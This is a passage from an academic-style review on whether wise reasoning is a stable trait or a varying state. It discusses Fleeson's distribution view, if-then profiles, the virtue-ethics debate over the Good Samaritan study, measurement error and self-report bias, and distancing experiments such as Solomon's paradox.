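William Fleeson defines traits in a way that rules this out. Suppose Carla, from the earlier example, rated her reasoning every day for a year, and we charted how often she gave herself each score. The chart would have a center, a width, and perhaps a longer tail on one side. Fleeson calls such a chart a density distribution because it shows where a person's states are densely packed. He defines the trait as the whole distribution, so if illness makes Carla's wise moments rarer, her distribution has shifted and she has become less wise, even if her best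 moments are as good as ever.

Fleeson introduced this definition in 2001 to resolve a long dispute about personality. In three experience-sampling studies, he asked people several times a day, for two to three weeks, to describe their current behavior. The typical participant regularly displayed nearly every level of each of the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists use most (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience). Introverts were sometimes talkative, and tidy people were sometimes careless. Yet people's averages were almost perfectly stable from one part of the study to the other. How much a person varied also differed between people and was stable over time.

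In studies like Fleeson's, roughly half to three quarters of the variance in Big Five states typically lies within people. For wise reasoning and intellectual humility, the figure was about 60 to 80 percent. Wise reasoning therefore seems somewhat more changeable than ordinary personality, but the ranges overlap, and the methods differ enough that a small gap means little. If the variation in the diaries showed that there are no wise people, the same reasoning would show that there are no extraverts.

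The averages in the German diary were much less stable than Fleeson's, with a correlation of .48 between odd and even days. Most of that difference is due to the number of reports, because four or five in each half don't give a very precise average for anyone. With thirty reports in each half, the aggregation formula gives an expected correlation of about .88 for wise reasoning and about .94 for a Big Five trait with an intraclass correlation of .35.

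Questionnaires about people's general character show the same pattern. Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher pooled fifteen experience-sampling studies in 2009 and found that people's Big Five questionnaire scores correlated .42 to .56 with their average states, and considerably less with any single state. Ardelt's scale does about as well, since its correlation with a single interview was about half the highest possible.

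#### What produces the distribution

A distribution describes how a person behaves but doesn't explain why, so Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme added an account of the causes and called the combination Whole Trait Theory. The causes include how people interpret events, what they want and what they believe. Carla may have a high average because she usually hears criticism as information and wants to stay on good terms with her critics, while Ana may hear the same words as an attack. These habits also explain why Carla has bad days, because they respond to circumstances. She may interpret a remark about her parenting differently from a remark about her work.

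*Wisdom As State versus Trait* (2019), a chapter in a handbook of wisdom research, recommends this framework for settling the dispute over whether wisdom is a trait or a state. Grossmann and Brienza, who also define traits as distributions of states, add that one foolish act shouldn't turn an otherwise remarkable leader into a fool. The researchers who have done most to document the effect of situations therefore accept the moderate version, but they reject the idea that a person's wisdom can be measured once and then taken for granted.

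The moderate version pays for this agreement by claiming less. It doesn't imply that anyone is wise enough to rely on in a crisis.

### Equal averages, different profiles

People with the same average score can still differ in a lasting way, because they may be wise in different situations. Psychologists describe such differences with if-then profiles, which set out how a person tends to act in each kind of situation. The invented scores below are for two people who each reported on two conflicts in spring and two in autumn.

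| | Family, spring | Family, autumn | Work, spring | Work, autumn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Hugo | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both average 3, so the between-person variance and the intraclass correlation are both zero. A researcher who relied on these figures alone would miss that it matters a lot which of the two you ask for help, because Gita is good with colleagues and poor with relatives, and Hugo is the reverse. Gita's four squared deviations from her average add up to 10. If we replace each score with her average for that kind of conflict, which is 1.5 for family and 4.5 for work, the squared deviations add up to 9. So nine tenths of the variation in her scores is a stable feature of Gita, and the same is true of Hugo.

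Within-person variance reflects both passing influences and lasting patterns in how a particular person responds to particular situations. The usual calculation of the intraclass correlation can't separate the two.

Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda found such patterns among children at a summer camp. Observers followed each child for more than 150 hours and recorded their behavior in several recurring situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children could be equally aggressive overall, while one lashed out at peers who teased and the other at adults who gave warnings. These profiles tended to recur over the summer, though less reliably than the children's overall levels of aggression might suggest.

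The same could be true of wise reasoning. Glück describes herself as good with strangers' problems and bad in family rows, which is an if-then profile. But showing that a profile is real takes repeated observations of the same person in the same kinds of situation. Nine diary entries, spread over quarrels, deadlines and minor annoyances, are too few. We therefore don't know how much of the variation in wise reasoning consists of stable profiles, and it could be a lot.

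### The parallel dispute in virtue ethics

Philosophers have had a similar argument about character. Virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle, puts good character at the center of morality. Gilbert Harman in 1999 and John Doris in *Lack of Character* (2002) objected that it relies on a false psychology. Virtue ethicists describe a compassionate person as someone who is compassionate across many different situations, including inconvenient ones. Harman and Doris argued that experiments show that few people are like that. Trivial features of a situation, which shouldn't matter to a compassionate person, have large effects on who helps.

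Their best-known example is John Darley and Daniel Batson's 1973 Good Samaritan study, to which Grossmann likens his own findings. Darley and Batson analyzed the behavior of 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on jobs for seminary graduates, and then walked to another building to record it. The researchers told some students they were already late, others that the assistant was ready for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

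Sixteen of the 40 students offered some help. The rate was 63 percent among those with time to spare, 45 percent among those on time and 10 percent among those running late. Among students who were about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53 percent helped, compared with 29 percent of the others. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few students, a real effect of that size could easily have gone undetected.

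Harman took results like these to suggest that there may be no character traits of the ordinary sort. Doris accepts that people have narrow traits, such as being brave when sailing with friends in rough weather, and doubts only that these add up to bravery in general. His narrow traits closely resemble if-then profiles.

Jayawickreme and colleagues replied in 2014 that these experiments can't show what Harman and Doris need them to show. Darley and Batson observed each student once and found that students in a hurry helped less often. To learn whether some students are more helpful than others, they would have had to follow the same students through many situations. Psychologists who do this find that each person's average behavior is stable, even though single acts vary a great deal. Situations can therefore have a strong effect on behavior even if there are stable differences between people.

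The effect of hurry is also smaller than it appears from the percentages. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments into correlations, and the correlation between hurry and helping was about −.39. That is no larger than many of the correlations between personality and behavior that critics of traits had dismissed as weak.

Doris replies to the argument from averages that virtue ethicists say a virtuous person will act well when it matters, and a high average doesn't guarantee that. Nobody calls a man compassionate for helping more often than his neighbors if he walks past a groaning stranger whenever he is late.

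The evidence on wise reasoning supports both sides of this exchange because they make different claims. Jayawickreme and colleagues argue that people differ in lasting ways, while Doris argues that these differences don't reliably predict what a person will do on a single occasion. Kristjánsson and colleagues report that virtue researchers now disagree about how much consistency to claim. Some rely on the distribution of a person's acts across all situations, while others expect consistency only within one type of situation.

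The experiment may be a better test of practical wisdom than of compassion. A late student had promised to help a researcher who was now waiting, and had to decide within seconds whether the stranger's need outweighed the promise. Someone with practical wisdom is supposed to be good at this kind of weighing. Very few of the late students stopped, which suggests that most people weigh such conflicts much better when they have time.

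### When stable qualities should matter most

In *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, Glück and Weststrate combine stable qualities and changing states in a single model. They ask why people's wisdom varies so much when people don't lose their knowledge of life from one day to the next, and answer that people can't always use what they know.

In the model, a problem that is important, uncertain and upsetting first puts a person in an emotional and motivational state. People are more likely to stay open, caring and calm if they have three lasting qualities, which are an interest in understanding things, concern for others, and skill at managing emotions. Their state then determines how much they can use their cognitive resources, which are knowledge of life and of themselves, awareness of uncertainty and of other perspectives, and the ability to examine their own thinking. Acting wisely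 requires both the right state and these resources, so a calm and kind person who understands little about people won't act wisely, and neither will an expert on human nature who is too angry to use that knowledge.

Suppose a neighbor asks Ines and Jonas for advice about a disputed inheritance. Both are calm because they have nothing at stake, and each would score about 4 out of 5 for wise reasoning. Then Ines's brother contests their mother's will, and Jonas's brother does the same. Ines stays curious about why her brother is hurt, and still scores 4. Jonas is furious, stops listening and scores 1. The stable difference between them was there all along, but the neighbor's problem was too easy to show it.

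Glück and Weststrate expect this generally. Many people are friendly and attentive in undemanding situations, and differences between people grow as situations get harder. If so, and researchers sorted people's reports by difficulty, the intraclass correlation should be higher for the hard situations than for the easy ones. The other views don't imply this. On the strong version, the wise should stand out in both. The distribution view is compatible with any pattern, and if-then profiles allow one person to be at their best in the situations where another is at their worst. Those who stress the power of situations have no particular reason to expect people to become more consistent under pressure.

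If the prediction is right, diaries of everyday trouble underestimate how much the person matters in serious situations, because they include so many small annoyances. But the prediction probably stops holding when a situation is too much for nearly everyone, as hurry apparently was for Darley and Batson's late students, because people then differ little.

Nobody has tested the prediction directly, partly because researchers have no agreed measure of wise behavior and can't ethically put people through a family crisis. As indirect evidence, Glück and Weststrate compared ten published correlations between wisdom measures. Measures that shared more of the model's components tended to correlate more highly (the rank correlation was .78). This supports their list of components, but not their claim about hard situations. They also note that no study has tested whether knowledge of life, which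 almost everyone regards as essential, is related to wisdom.

The Austrian interviews don't fit the model well. Participants talked about the most difficult conflicts and events of their lives, but their two interviews correlated only about .30, not much higher than the correlation between two days in the German diary. Glück and Weststrate could answer that recalling a crisis in a quiet room is different from being in one. But that answer also limits what the model implies about idealized reflection. If people deliberate calmly, with plenty of time and nothing personal at stake, differences in how well they manage their emotions should matter less, and what each of them knows should matter more.

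## Whether the measured variation is real

Both sides of the dispute accept that most of the variance in wise-reasoning scores lies within people, but they disagree about what produces it. Someone's score can fall because they reasoned worse, but also because they misread a question, had little need for wise reasoning that day, or remember a quarrel inaccurately. If these other factors produced most of the variation, people's reasoning would be steadier than it appears in the diaries, and the state in which people deliberate would matter less to a theory of idealized reflection.

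### Random error

The simple model counts random error as within-person variance. Such error can arise when someone clicks hastily or reads a question differently on Tuesday than on Monday. In the example of Ana, Ben and Carla, the between-person variance was 0.5 and the within-person variance was 2, which gave an intraclass correlation of .20. If half of the within-person variance is error, only 1 reflects real change, and the corrected correlation is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or .33.

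| Share of within-person variance that is error | Corrected intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| none | .20 |
| one quarter | .25 |
| one half | .33 |
| three quarters | .50 |

At least three quarters of the within-person variance would have to be error for lasting differences between people to be as large as real changes within them.

Brienza and colleagues can rule out this much random error in their Situated Wise Reasoning Scale. Their evidence is Cronbach's alpha, which uses the agreement among a questionnaire's items to estimate how much of the variance in total scores is free of item-by-item noise. Alpha was .91 to .94 in a sample of 300 adults, so noise made up less than a tenth of the variance. These adults' scores for two conflicts correlated .29, and correcting for the noise raises that only to about .32. The German diary used a shorter questionnaire, and Brienza and colleagues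 think its lower reliability helps explain why people looked less consistent there. If half of the diary's within-person variance were error, its corrected figure would be .33, almost the same as their .32.

Cronbach's alpha doesn't detect errors that affect a whole questionnaire at once. Someone with a headache may choose low numbers for every item, and the answers will still be consistent with one another.

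#### Models that separate state from error

Psychologists use latent state-trait models to separate real change from random error. "Latent" means that researchers can't observe a quantity directly, so they infer it from patterns in the scores. These models divide each score into a trait, a departure from the trait on that occasion, and measurement error. Researchers normally need at least two measures on each occasion to do this, such as two halves of a questionnaire.

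Suppose a group fills in both halves on two days, and each half has a variance of 1. The two halves correlate .60 on the same day, but one half on the first day correlates only .20 with the other half on the second. The trait must be whatever lasts across days, so its variance is .20. The halves share another .40 only when people answer them on the same day, and this is state variance. The other .40 is error. Leaving out the error, the trait accounts for .20 / .60, or a third, of the variance that remains, as in the table above.

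The example compares different halves across days because the same half might bring out the same quirk twice, for instance if one person always misunderstands a particular statement. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* handles this by adding a fourth component for each task, and applies the analysis to 24 cognitive tests that participants took twice. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* uses latent state-trait models to test whether apes differ in lasting abilities, such as drawing causal inferences, or only in how attentive or motivated they happen to be.

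No study of wisdom seems to have used one of these models. *Longitudinal Association Between Mindfulness and Wisdom* (2025) comes close. It gave 719 Chinese first-year students the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale three times and used a model that separates each student's stable level from their ups and downs. But the model used one average score per round, so the ups and downs still include measurement error. *Single‑Factor Longitudinal Models for Single‑Indicator Data* (Geiser, 2020) shows that researchers can analyze one score per occasion if they make extra assumptions, such as which hidden quantities are independent, but the answer then depends partly on those assumptions.

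Researchers can easily mistake measurement error for real changes in a person's state. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users and had a language model answer personality and other questionnaires as if it had written each post. About 74 percent of the variance lay within users. They call this share "state", although by their own formula it also includes error. They argue that it can't be noise because all 26 scales gave similar percentages under two ways of analyzing the text. But the two methods' scores on the same scale barely correlated, with an average of .06. The similar percentages across 26 different qualities may reflect the scoring procedure more than the users.

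### Situations that ask for little

A low score for wise reasoning isn't necessarily a lapse. Someone who has missed a train or has a flat tire, for example, has nobody to compromise with. To tell whether a low score is a lapse, a researcher needs to know how much wise reasoning the situation called for. In the invented example below, a judge has rated this on the same 1-to-5 scale as the participants' own scores.

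| Occasion | Called for | Karim | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed train | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dispute with a landlord | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Quarrel with a sister | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Karim and Lena both average 3. Karim's within-person variance is 4, yet he always does what the situation calls for. Lena's variance is zero, and she falls two points short in the situations that call for the most wise reasoning. So adjusting for what each situation demands could reveal either more or less variation in quality than the raw scores contain.

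The German diary by Grossmann and colleagues and the year-long study by Smith and colleagues both suggest that demand affects the scores. Brienza and colleagues also asked 300 adults about two conflicts each, and people tended to report wiser reasoning about the one they thought more serious. People who reported wiser reasoning on average didn't clearly rate their conflicts as more serious, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the pattern between people differs from the pattern within them.

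A person who saves their effort for serious conflicts is behaving sensibly, but their scores will vary. The scale adds to this variation because one of its statements is "Viewed it as very important that we resolve the situation". Someone who considers a dispute over a parking space trivial will rightly rate that statement low.

Some features are also more stable across conflicts than others, in a way that fits this explanation. People's scores in two distinct conflicts correlated only .16 for the search for compromise, .18 for considering the other person's perspective, .24 for intellectual humility, and .45 for taking an outsider's viewpoint. Seeking a compromise makes sense with some opponents and not with others, whereas anyone can imagine how a quarrel would look to a stranger. Unreliable measurement doesn't explain the low correlation for compromise, since responses to the items measuring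 it were consistent with one another.

Demand can't be the whole explanation, however. When Brienza and colleagues asked people only about conflicts, which nearly always involve someone else's perspective, most of the variance still lay within people. Differences in demand also can't explain the problem-specific variance in the 1997 study by Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes, because everyone faced the same three problems. Some of that variance must be error, though, and some may come from people knowing more about one problem than another.

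### Reports of reasoning that may not have happened

People may also report reasoning they didn't do. After a quarrel, a man might honestly remember trying to see his wife's side when he had only been waiting for her to finish. Brienza and colleagues designed their scale to reduce this problem by asking about one recent conflict. They tested it on 4,463 people, most of them American online workers.

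Brienza and colleagues started with 46 statements about seven aspects of wise reasoning and kept the 21 that best represented them. The final scale covers the four features and the use of an outsider's viewpoint. They dropped the statements that a wise reasoner should deny, because people answered these alike regardless of content. This made the scale neater but removed a safeguard against people who tend to agree with everything. Such people will get high scores, because every remaining statement describes something wise.

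#### The tests for bias

Brienza and colleagues compared the scale with three general wisdom questionnaires, including Ardelt's. One test used statements such as "I never regret my decisions". Hardly anyone could truthfully agree strongly with such statements, so people who often do are probably deceiving themselves. Similar statements measured impression management, or trying to look good to others. To measure the bias blind spot, the researchers had people rate how prone they and the average American were to self-serving bias. A wider gap in their own favor counted as a larger blind spot.

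| Correlation with | Self-deception | Impression management | Bias blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | −.05 | .07 | −.01 |
| Three general wisdom questionnaires | .17 to .36 | .22 to .40 | .18 to .25 |
| Scale's statements in general form | .17 | .30 | not tested |

The bottom row is the most informative. Brienza and colleagues rewrote some of the scale's statements as general claims, such as "I keep an eye out for ways things might change over time", and gave them to 501 students. The content was much the same, but self-flattery now affected the scores. The focus on a concrete event therefore seems to protect the scale from self-flattery.

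However, the bias tests are themselves general questionnaires about what people are like. A person who exaggerates on one such questionnaire will probably exaggerate on another, and that alone could produce many of the correlations in the lower rows. The tests show only that people who generally flatter themselves don't get especially high scores for a particular conflict, not that their reports of it are accurate.

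#### Comparing reports with what people wrote

Another study by Brienza and colleagues tested accuracy more directly. In March 2014, just after the Crimean referendum, participants read a summary of the conflict in Ukraine and wrote what they thought would happen, why, and what should be done. They then used the scale to report how they had reasoned while writing. Two trained raters judged the written answers.

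People's reports, made just minutes after they reasoned, had a statistically clear but weak link to the raters' scores. It was equivalent to a correlation of about .19, which means the reports explained less than 4 percent of the variance in the scores. Reported intellectual humility on its own didn't clearly predict the ratings. Brienza and colleagues point out that self-reports of other personal qualities agree with observers' ratings about as poorly. The raters also saw only what people wrote, which may have left out doubts they had considered. Still, it's hard to see why reports about a quarrel from last month should be much more accurate than these.

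The reports do carry some information, though. People who reported wiser reasoning about a personal conflict were more likely to cooperate in a game about sharing a fishery (a correlation of .17 among 261 people), although they weren't playing for money. They were also somewhat less likely to say they had retaliated in the conflict. And when the 300 adults described two conflicts each, they reported a better balance between asserting themselves and accommodating the other person in the conflict where they also reported wiser reasoning. Random error couldn't produce that pattern, but it could arise if people remembered their behavior in one of the conflicts more favorably overall.

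Inaccurate self-reports don't always exaggerate within-person variance. If Karim always overrates himself by one point, his average is too high but the variation in his scores is accurate. But if he overrates himself only after quarrels that end well, his scores will vary more than his reasoning did. According to the University of Chicago's *Wisdom in the News*, wise people may score themselves too low because wisdom involves humility, while foolish people may score themselves too high. That would bring people's averages closer together and make the lasting differences between them look smaller than they are.

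The Austrian interviews are the best evidence that self-report doesn't cause most of the variation. Trained raters scored those interviews, and people were still about as inconsistent as in the self-report studies.

### Two conflicts in an hour, or two years apart

Brienza and colleagues asked 290 earlier participants to describe a conflict again at least two years later, and scores on the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale correlated at .48 between the two reports. This is much stronger evidence of stability than the .48 in the German diary study, because each person gave only one report each time, while the diary study compared averages over several days.

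The two-year figure is surprisingly high compared with the .29 for two conflicts in a single session, since people should change more in two years than in half an hour. (Brienza and colleagues give .29 in their results and .31 in their discussion.) But participants in the two-year study could choose any conflict, and many may have chosen a similar one again. In the single session, the second conflict had to involve a different kind of relationship, such as one with a relative rather than a friend. If this difference explains the gap, part of what looks like fluctuation consists of if-then profiles, such as being wise with friends and unwise with relatives.

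With some strong assumptions, we can roughly divide the variance in a single score. About .29 comes from differences between people that hold across kinds of conflict. Another .19 (.48 minus .29) comes from differences between people that are specific to one kind of conflict. Item-level noise accounts for about .08. The remaining .44 is specific to the occasion and includes real changes in reasoning, differences in demand and lapses of memory. The simple method would have counted everything except the first .29, a total of .71, as within-person variance.

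These numbers are only a guide, because the two studies used different people. The .44 may be too high, because some people probably chose a different kind of conflict after two years and some had really changed. It may be too low if people answer questionnaires in a habitual way unrelated to how they reason, since that habit would count as stability. But by this estimate, real changes from one occasion to another make up less than two thirds of the within-person variance, and possibly much less.

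### Event reports and general questionnaires

Smith and colleagues compared reports about single events with ratings of personality traits, which people usually make by averaging over many situations. A fairer comparison would use reports of how extraverted or careful people were on particular occasions. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* gives intraclass correlations of .18 to .33 for such reports of the Big Five. The figures for wise reasoning and intellectual humility are no lower, at about .19 to .41. This removes most of the grounds for calling wisdom unusually changeable, although it doesn't make anyone's wise reasoning more stable.

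The wording of the questionnaire may help to explain why the Chinese students looked so consistent. The intraclass correlation for their wise reasoning was .56, far above the .20 in the German diary study. The students recalled a recent conflict each time, but the example statement in *Longitudinal Association Between Mindfulness and Wisdom* is, in translation, about whether someone "can empathize with others' perspectives", which sounds like a general ability. The rounds were also only one to two months apart, so some students may have described trouble with the same roommate more than once.

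One result doesn't fit this explanation. Brienza and colleagues also repeated three general wisdom questionnaires after two years, and the correlations were .42, .53 and .54, close to the .48 for event reports. But each correlation comes from only about 40 people, so the true value behind the .42 could plausibly be anywhere from about .13 to .64.

### Who takes part

Wisdom researchers often study students and people paid small amounts to fill in online surveys. If few of them are very wise, the between-person variance will be smaller than in the whole population, and so will the intraclass correlation. Suppose a sample has a between-person variance of .20 and a within-person variance of .80, which gives an intraclass correlation of .20. If the between-person variance were twice as large in the population, the correlation there would be .40 / 1.20, or .33. For the correlation to reach .50,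 the between-person variance would have to be four times as large.

Very wise people are probably too rare to raise the intraclass correlation much. If enough of them were added to make up 1 percent of the sample, and each had an average score three standard deviations above the mean for everyone else, the between-person variance would grow by about 9 percent and the intraclass correlation would rise from .20 to about .21. Differences in age, education and culture could matter more, because they affect many people.

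The existing samples don't fit the objection well either. Half of the Austrians in Glück's interviews had been nominated as wise, yet the interviews showed little consistency. The Chinese students were a narrower group than most, all beginners from 11 classes at two universities, yet they produced one of the highest consistency figures. The questions seem to have mattered more than the choice of participants.

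The objection is stronger against conclusions about exceptional people, because a few people who reasoned wisely nearly every day would hardly change the figure even if they took part.

### A study that would settle it

Most existing data can't separate these explanations. *Wisdom in time* (Grossmann, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, found that many conclusions about how wisdom develops, or what it leads to, rest on data from one point in time. In such a study, each person's score combines trait, state and error in unknown proportions. If people with higher scores are happier, wisdom may make people happy, or people in a good mood may remember their conflicts more kindly. Grossmann and colleagues want researchers to state formally whether a theory is about differences between people or changes within them, and then to collect matching data.

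A better study would need two parts. In the laboratory, several hundred adults, some of them nominated as wise, would think aloud about one problem on each of twelve days. The researchers would first make sure that the problems were equally demanding, then vary their order from person to person. A different pair of coders would rate each session's transcript, so that a good impression from one session couldn't affect the ratings of another. With two sets of ratings, the researchers could fit a latent state-trait model. Neither differences in demand nor faulty self-reports could explain any state variance they found.

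During the same months, participants would use the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale to report how they reasoned about twelve real conflicts, three each with friends, co-workers, partners and relatives. Repeating each kind of conflict would show how much of the variation consists of stable if-then profiles. The other person in each conflict would rate the participant's behavior on the same statements. Independent judges would read a description of each conflict that leaves out the participant's reasoning, and rate how much the situation required each feature of wise reasoning. Participants would also report their Big Five states for the same events, to make the comparison with personality fair.

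Brienza and colleagues suggest three reports as a compromise. But with a correlation of .29 between distinct conflicts, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of only .55 for three reports, compared with .83 for twelve.

If participants' scores varied in daily life but the other parties noticed no difference, faulty memory would be the likely cause. If the scores followed the judges' ratings of what each conflict called for, people would mostly be adapting to their circumstances. If people reasoned steadily in the laboratory but had real lapses at home, that would suggest that they reason less wisely mainly in the heat of a conflict, and that calm deliberation would remove much of the problem. But if the coders also found large day-to-day swings on equally demanding problems, even people who deliberate calmly and at length would reason less wisely on some days.

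## Whether wise reasoning can be produced on purpose

A theory of idealized reflection can ask people to deliberate in a wise state only if someone knows how to produce that state. Nobody knows how if wise reasoning varies mainly with sleep, passing moods and chance. Psychologists have tried to make people reason more wisely, mostly by changing the viewpoint from which they think about a problem. These attempts have often worked, but the effects have tended to shrink as the experiments moved from imagined scenarios to people's own lives.

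### A friend's betrayal and one's own

People commonly reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own, a pattern that Grossmann and Kross (2014) named after King Solomon in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*. The researchers asked 104 University of Michigan students who were in relationships to imagine an infidelity. Half imagined that their own partner had slept with one of their close friends, and the other half imagined the same thing happening to their best friend. After thinking for a few minutes about how the relationship would develop, the students rated how important it was to have more information and to look for a compromise, and how much they had considered the other people's perspectives. They also listed the outcomes they could foresee, which raters counted.

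The students who thought about their friend scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher. If we picked one student from each group at random, the one thinking about a friend would score higher about four times in five.

Two further experiments also told participants which viewpoint to take for about a minute. Some took an immersed view, asking themselves "Why am I feeling this way?" and using "I" and "me" as much as possible. Others took a distanced view and used their own name, so someone called Maya would ask "Why is Maya feeling this way?" One experiment reused the infidelity story with 120 students. The other used a betrayal involving friends or relatives, with 469 American adults aged 20 to 40 or 60 to 80. The table converts the published test statistics into standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size.

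| Participants | Advantage of someone else's problem over one's own | Gain from distancing on one's own problem |
|---|---|---|
| 104 students | 1.1 | not tested |
| 120 students | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 469 adults | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Distancing closed most of the gap among the 120 students but only about three fifths of it among the 469 adults. The remaining gap among the adults, about 0.2 standard deviations, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Grossmann and Kross pooled the two experiments, they found no significant difference between distanced thinking about oneself and thinking about someone else. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from about −1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations, so a large gap could remain. The evidence shows that distancing narrows the gap but is too imprecise to show that it closes the gap completely.

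Older adults had the same gap as younger ones, so decades of experience with conflict apparently don't protect people from it.

The lower scores also may not always reflect less wisdom. Someone whose partner has just slept with their friend may have good reasons not to look for a compromise, but not looking for one lowers their score.

#### Real conflicts

The gap is smaller when people think about real conflicts. *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) reports that two 2017 studies by Huynh and colleagues found only a marginal difference overall. Intellectual humility was the only feature that differed in both studies, and people who cared strongly about being virtuous showed no gap.

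Xu and colleagues asked 399 people online to recall a close relationship that was going badly, either their own or a friend's. Participants rated how useful each strategy on the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale would be for resolving the conflict. The average rating was 3.73 out of 5 for friends' conflicts and 3.50 for people's own, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

These ratings measure what people think would help, which may differ from what they do. Recalled conflicts also add a problem, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because people know much more about their own quarrels than about their friends'. So someone who admits to knowing less about a friend's marriage than about their own may simply be right.

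The gap may also depend on culture. In two studies, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, asked people in China and the United States for the same kind of ratings. Americans rated the strategies 0.16 and 0.25 points higher for a friend's conflict than for their own, while Chinese participants rated them only 0.05 and 0.03 points higher. Cheng and colleagues suggest that many Chinese people include close friends in their sense of self, so a friend's quarrel doesn't feel distant.

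This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. In the first study, which had 469 participants, the difference between the two countries could easily have arisen by chance (p = .33). The researchers had also chosen their sample sizes to detect a much larger effect than the overall gap they found.

Fengyan Wang of Nanjing Normal University worked on both the 2022 and the 2026 articles, so a group outside the original laboratories has also found Solomon's paradox. But neither article tested whether distancing reduces the paradox.

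### How distance might help

Jonas, from an earlier example, gives a neighbor sensible advice about a disputed inheritance but stops listening when his own brother contests their mother's will. Grossmann and Kross favor the explanation that he is immersed in his own point of view and has no distance from the dispute. His attention narrows to what his brother just said and how it felt, and he treats his own view as fact.

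Suppose Jonas now has to complete the sentence "Jonas is angry because ..." He has to describe himself as he would describe someone else, so he sees more of the situation, including that his brother has also lost their mother. Once he sees that his brother's view differs from his own, he may notice what he doesn't know, such as what their mother promised each of them. With both views in mind, he can imagine several ways the dispute might end, possibly including a settlement.

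If this is right, distancing should also help with problems that aren't quarrels. Kross and Grossmann (2012) tested this in *Boosting wisdom*, using job prospects and politics. In the first experiment, 57 students and recent graduates who had failed to find a job talked to an interviewer about how the recession would affect their careers. Some were told to imagine events unfolding before their own eyes, and others to imagine them "as if you were a distant observer". Two raters scored the transcripts without knowing which instruction each person had received.

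People who took the observer's view scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher both for recognizing the limits of their knowledge and for recognizing that things might change. One graduate, for example, planned to go to veterinary school but admitted not understanding the economy well enough to know what would happen. Trained raters scored the responses, which makes this better evidence than self-ratings, but with only 57 people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.2 standard deviations.

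The second experiment, held three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, involved 54 students with strong political views, 47 liberal and 7 conservative. They reasoned about how political issues would develop over the next four years if the candidate they opposed won. To create distance, the researchers had some of them imagine that they lived in Iceland. These students reasoned more wisely and, according to HealthDay's *Psychological Distancing May Be Key to Wisdom*, became less polarized. Some even signed up for a discussion group with members of both parties, which is one of the few signs in this research that distancing changes what people do as well as what they say.

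#### The big picture and the details

Kross and Grossmann's explanation implies that stepping back helps because people see the bigger picture. *The Wise Mind Balances the Abstract and the Concrete* (Grossmann, Peetz and colleagues, 2024) found that details matter too. Across samples totaling 1,151 people in North America and the United Kingdom, those who reported wiser reasoning had thought more about both the broader meaning of a situation and its specifics, such as what they were saying and doing at the time.

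In the last of these studies, 297 people imagined themselves in six conflicts spread over three sessions. For each conflict, they picked the eight thoughts that had occupied them most and put them in order. People who often switched between abstract and concrete thoughts reported wiser reasoning (a standardized coefficient of .20). But a given person's reasoning wasn't clearly wiser in the conflicts where they switched more than usual (.02), so researchers can't assume that telling someone to switch more would help. Smith and colleagues found the same difference between people and occasions for the features of wise reasoning.

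A person tended to reason more wisely on occasions when they thought more abstractly than usual, and also when they thought more concretely. An instruction that made people lose sight of the details might therefore do harm as well as good. This evidence is not experimental, however. In a pilot study, the researchers tried to change how abstractly people thought, but failed.

Xu and colleagues examined whether mood and self-transcendence (here, a sense of self that reaches beyond one's own concerns) could explain the gap. People thinking about their own conflicts reported slightly worse moods and slightly less self-transcendence, and together these differences accounted for about a third of it. But participants apparently answered the questions about mood and self-transcendence after rating the strategies. Rating a strategy as useful might have improved their mood, so the influence could run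 the other way.

### Advice from someone who isn't there

Another way to leave one's own viewpoint is to ask what somebody else would say. In 1996 Ursula Staudinger and Paul Baltes tried this with problems like those in the Berlin research. Some participants imagined discussing the problem with a person of their choice before answering. They scored almost one standard deviation higher than people who answered in the usual way. Participants who discussed the problem with a real partner and then had time to think alone gained about as much.

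This would be among the largest effects in the field, but thinking time confounds it. In the usual procedure, people start answering soon after they hear the problem. Those who held the imaginary conversation had extra minutes, during which they could also have remembered a similar case or reconsidered their first reaction. A fair comparison group would spend the same time thinking in silence. Even then, some people in it would probably wonder what a friend or parent would advise, since many people do that without being told to.

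The confound between extra time and imaginary advisers matters less for a theory of idealized reflection than for psychology, because the idealized conditions can include both. But it does affect which conditions the theory needs. If the extra minutes produced the whole gain, requiring people to wait before answering would be enough.

### A month and a week in the third person

In the experiments so far, people reasoned while an instruction was fresh in their minds. *Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether practice would make people wiser about later conflicts, when nobody was telling them how to think. Its two experiments had 555 participants in total.

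In the first study, 149 Canadians with an average age of 22 kept an online diary for four weeks. At the end of each day they reported whether they had experienced certain kinds of social event, such as an argument, an irritating encounter or a celebration. They then described one event and their thoughts about it. Half wrote in the first person and half in the third person, using their own name. Participants skipped the exercise on days without a suitable event, so they completed only about nine exercises each on average.

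Participants came to a laboratory a week before and a week after the diary period. Each time, they recalled a recent conflict or irritating encounter and wrote about it, with no instruction on what viewpoint to take. Two raters scored the essays from 1 to 5, looking for the four features of wise reasoning and for attempts to resolve the conflict. The raters did not know the hypothesis or which training each participant had received.

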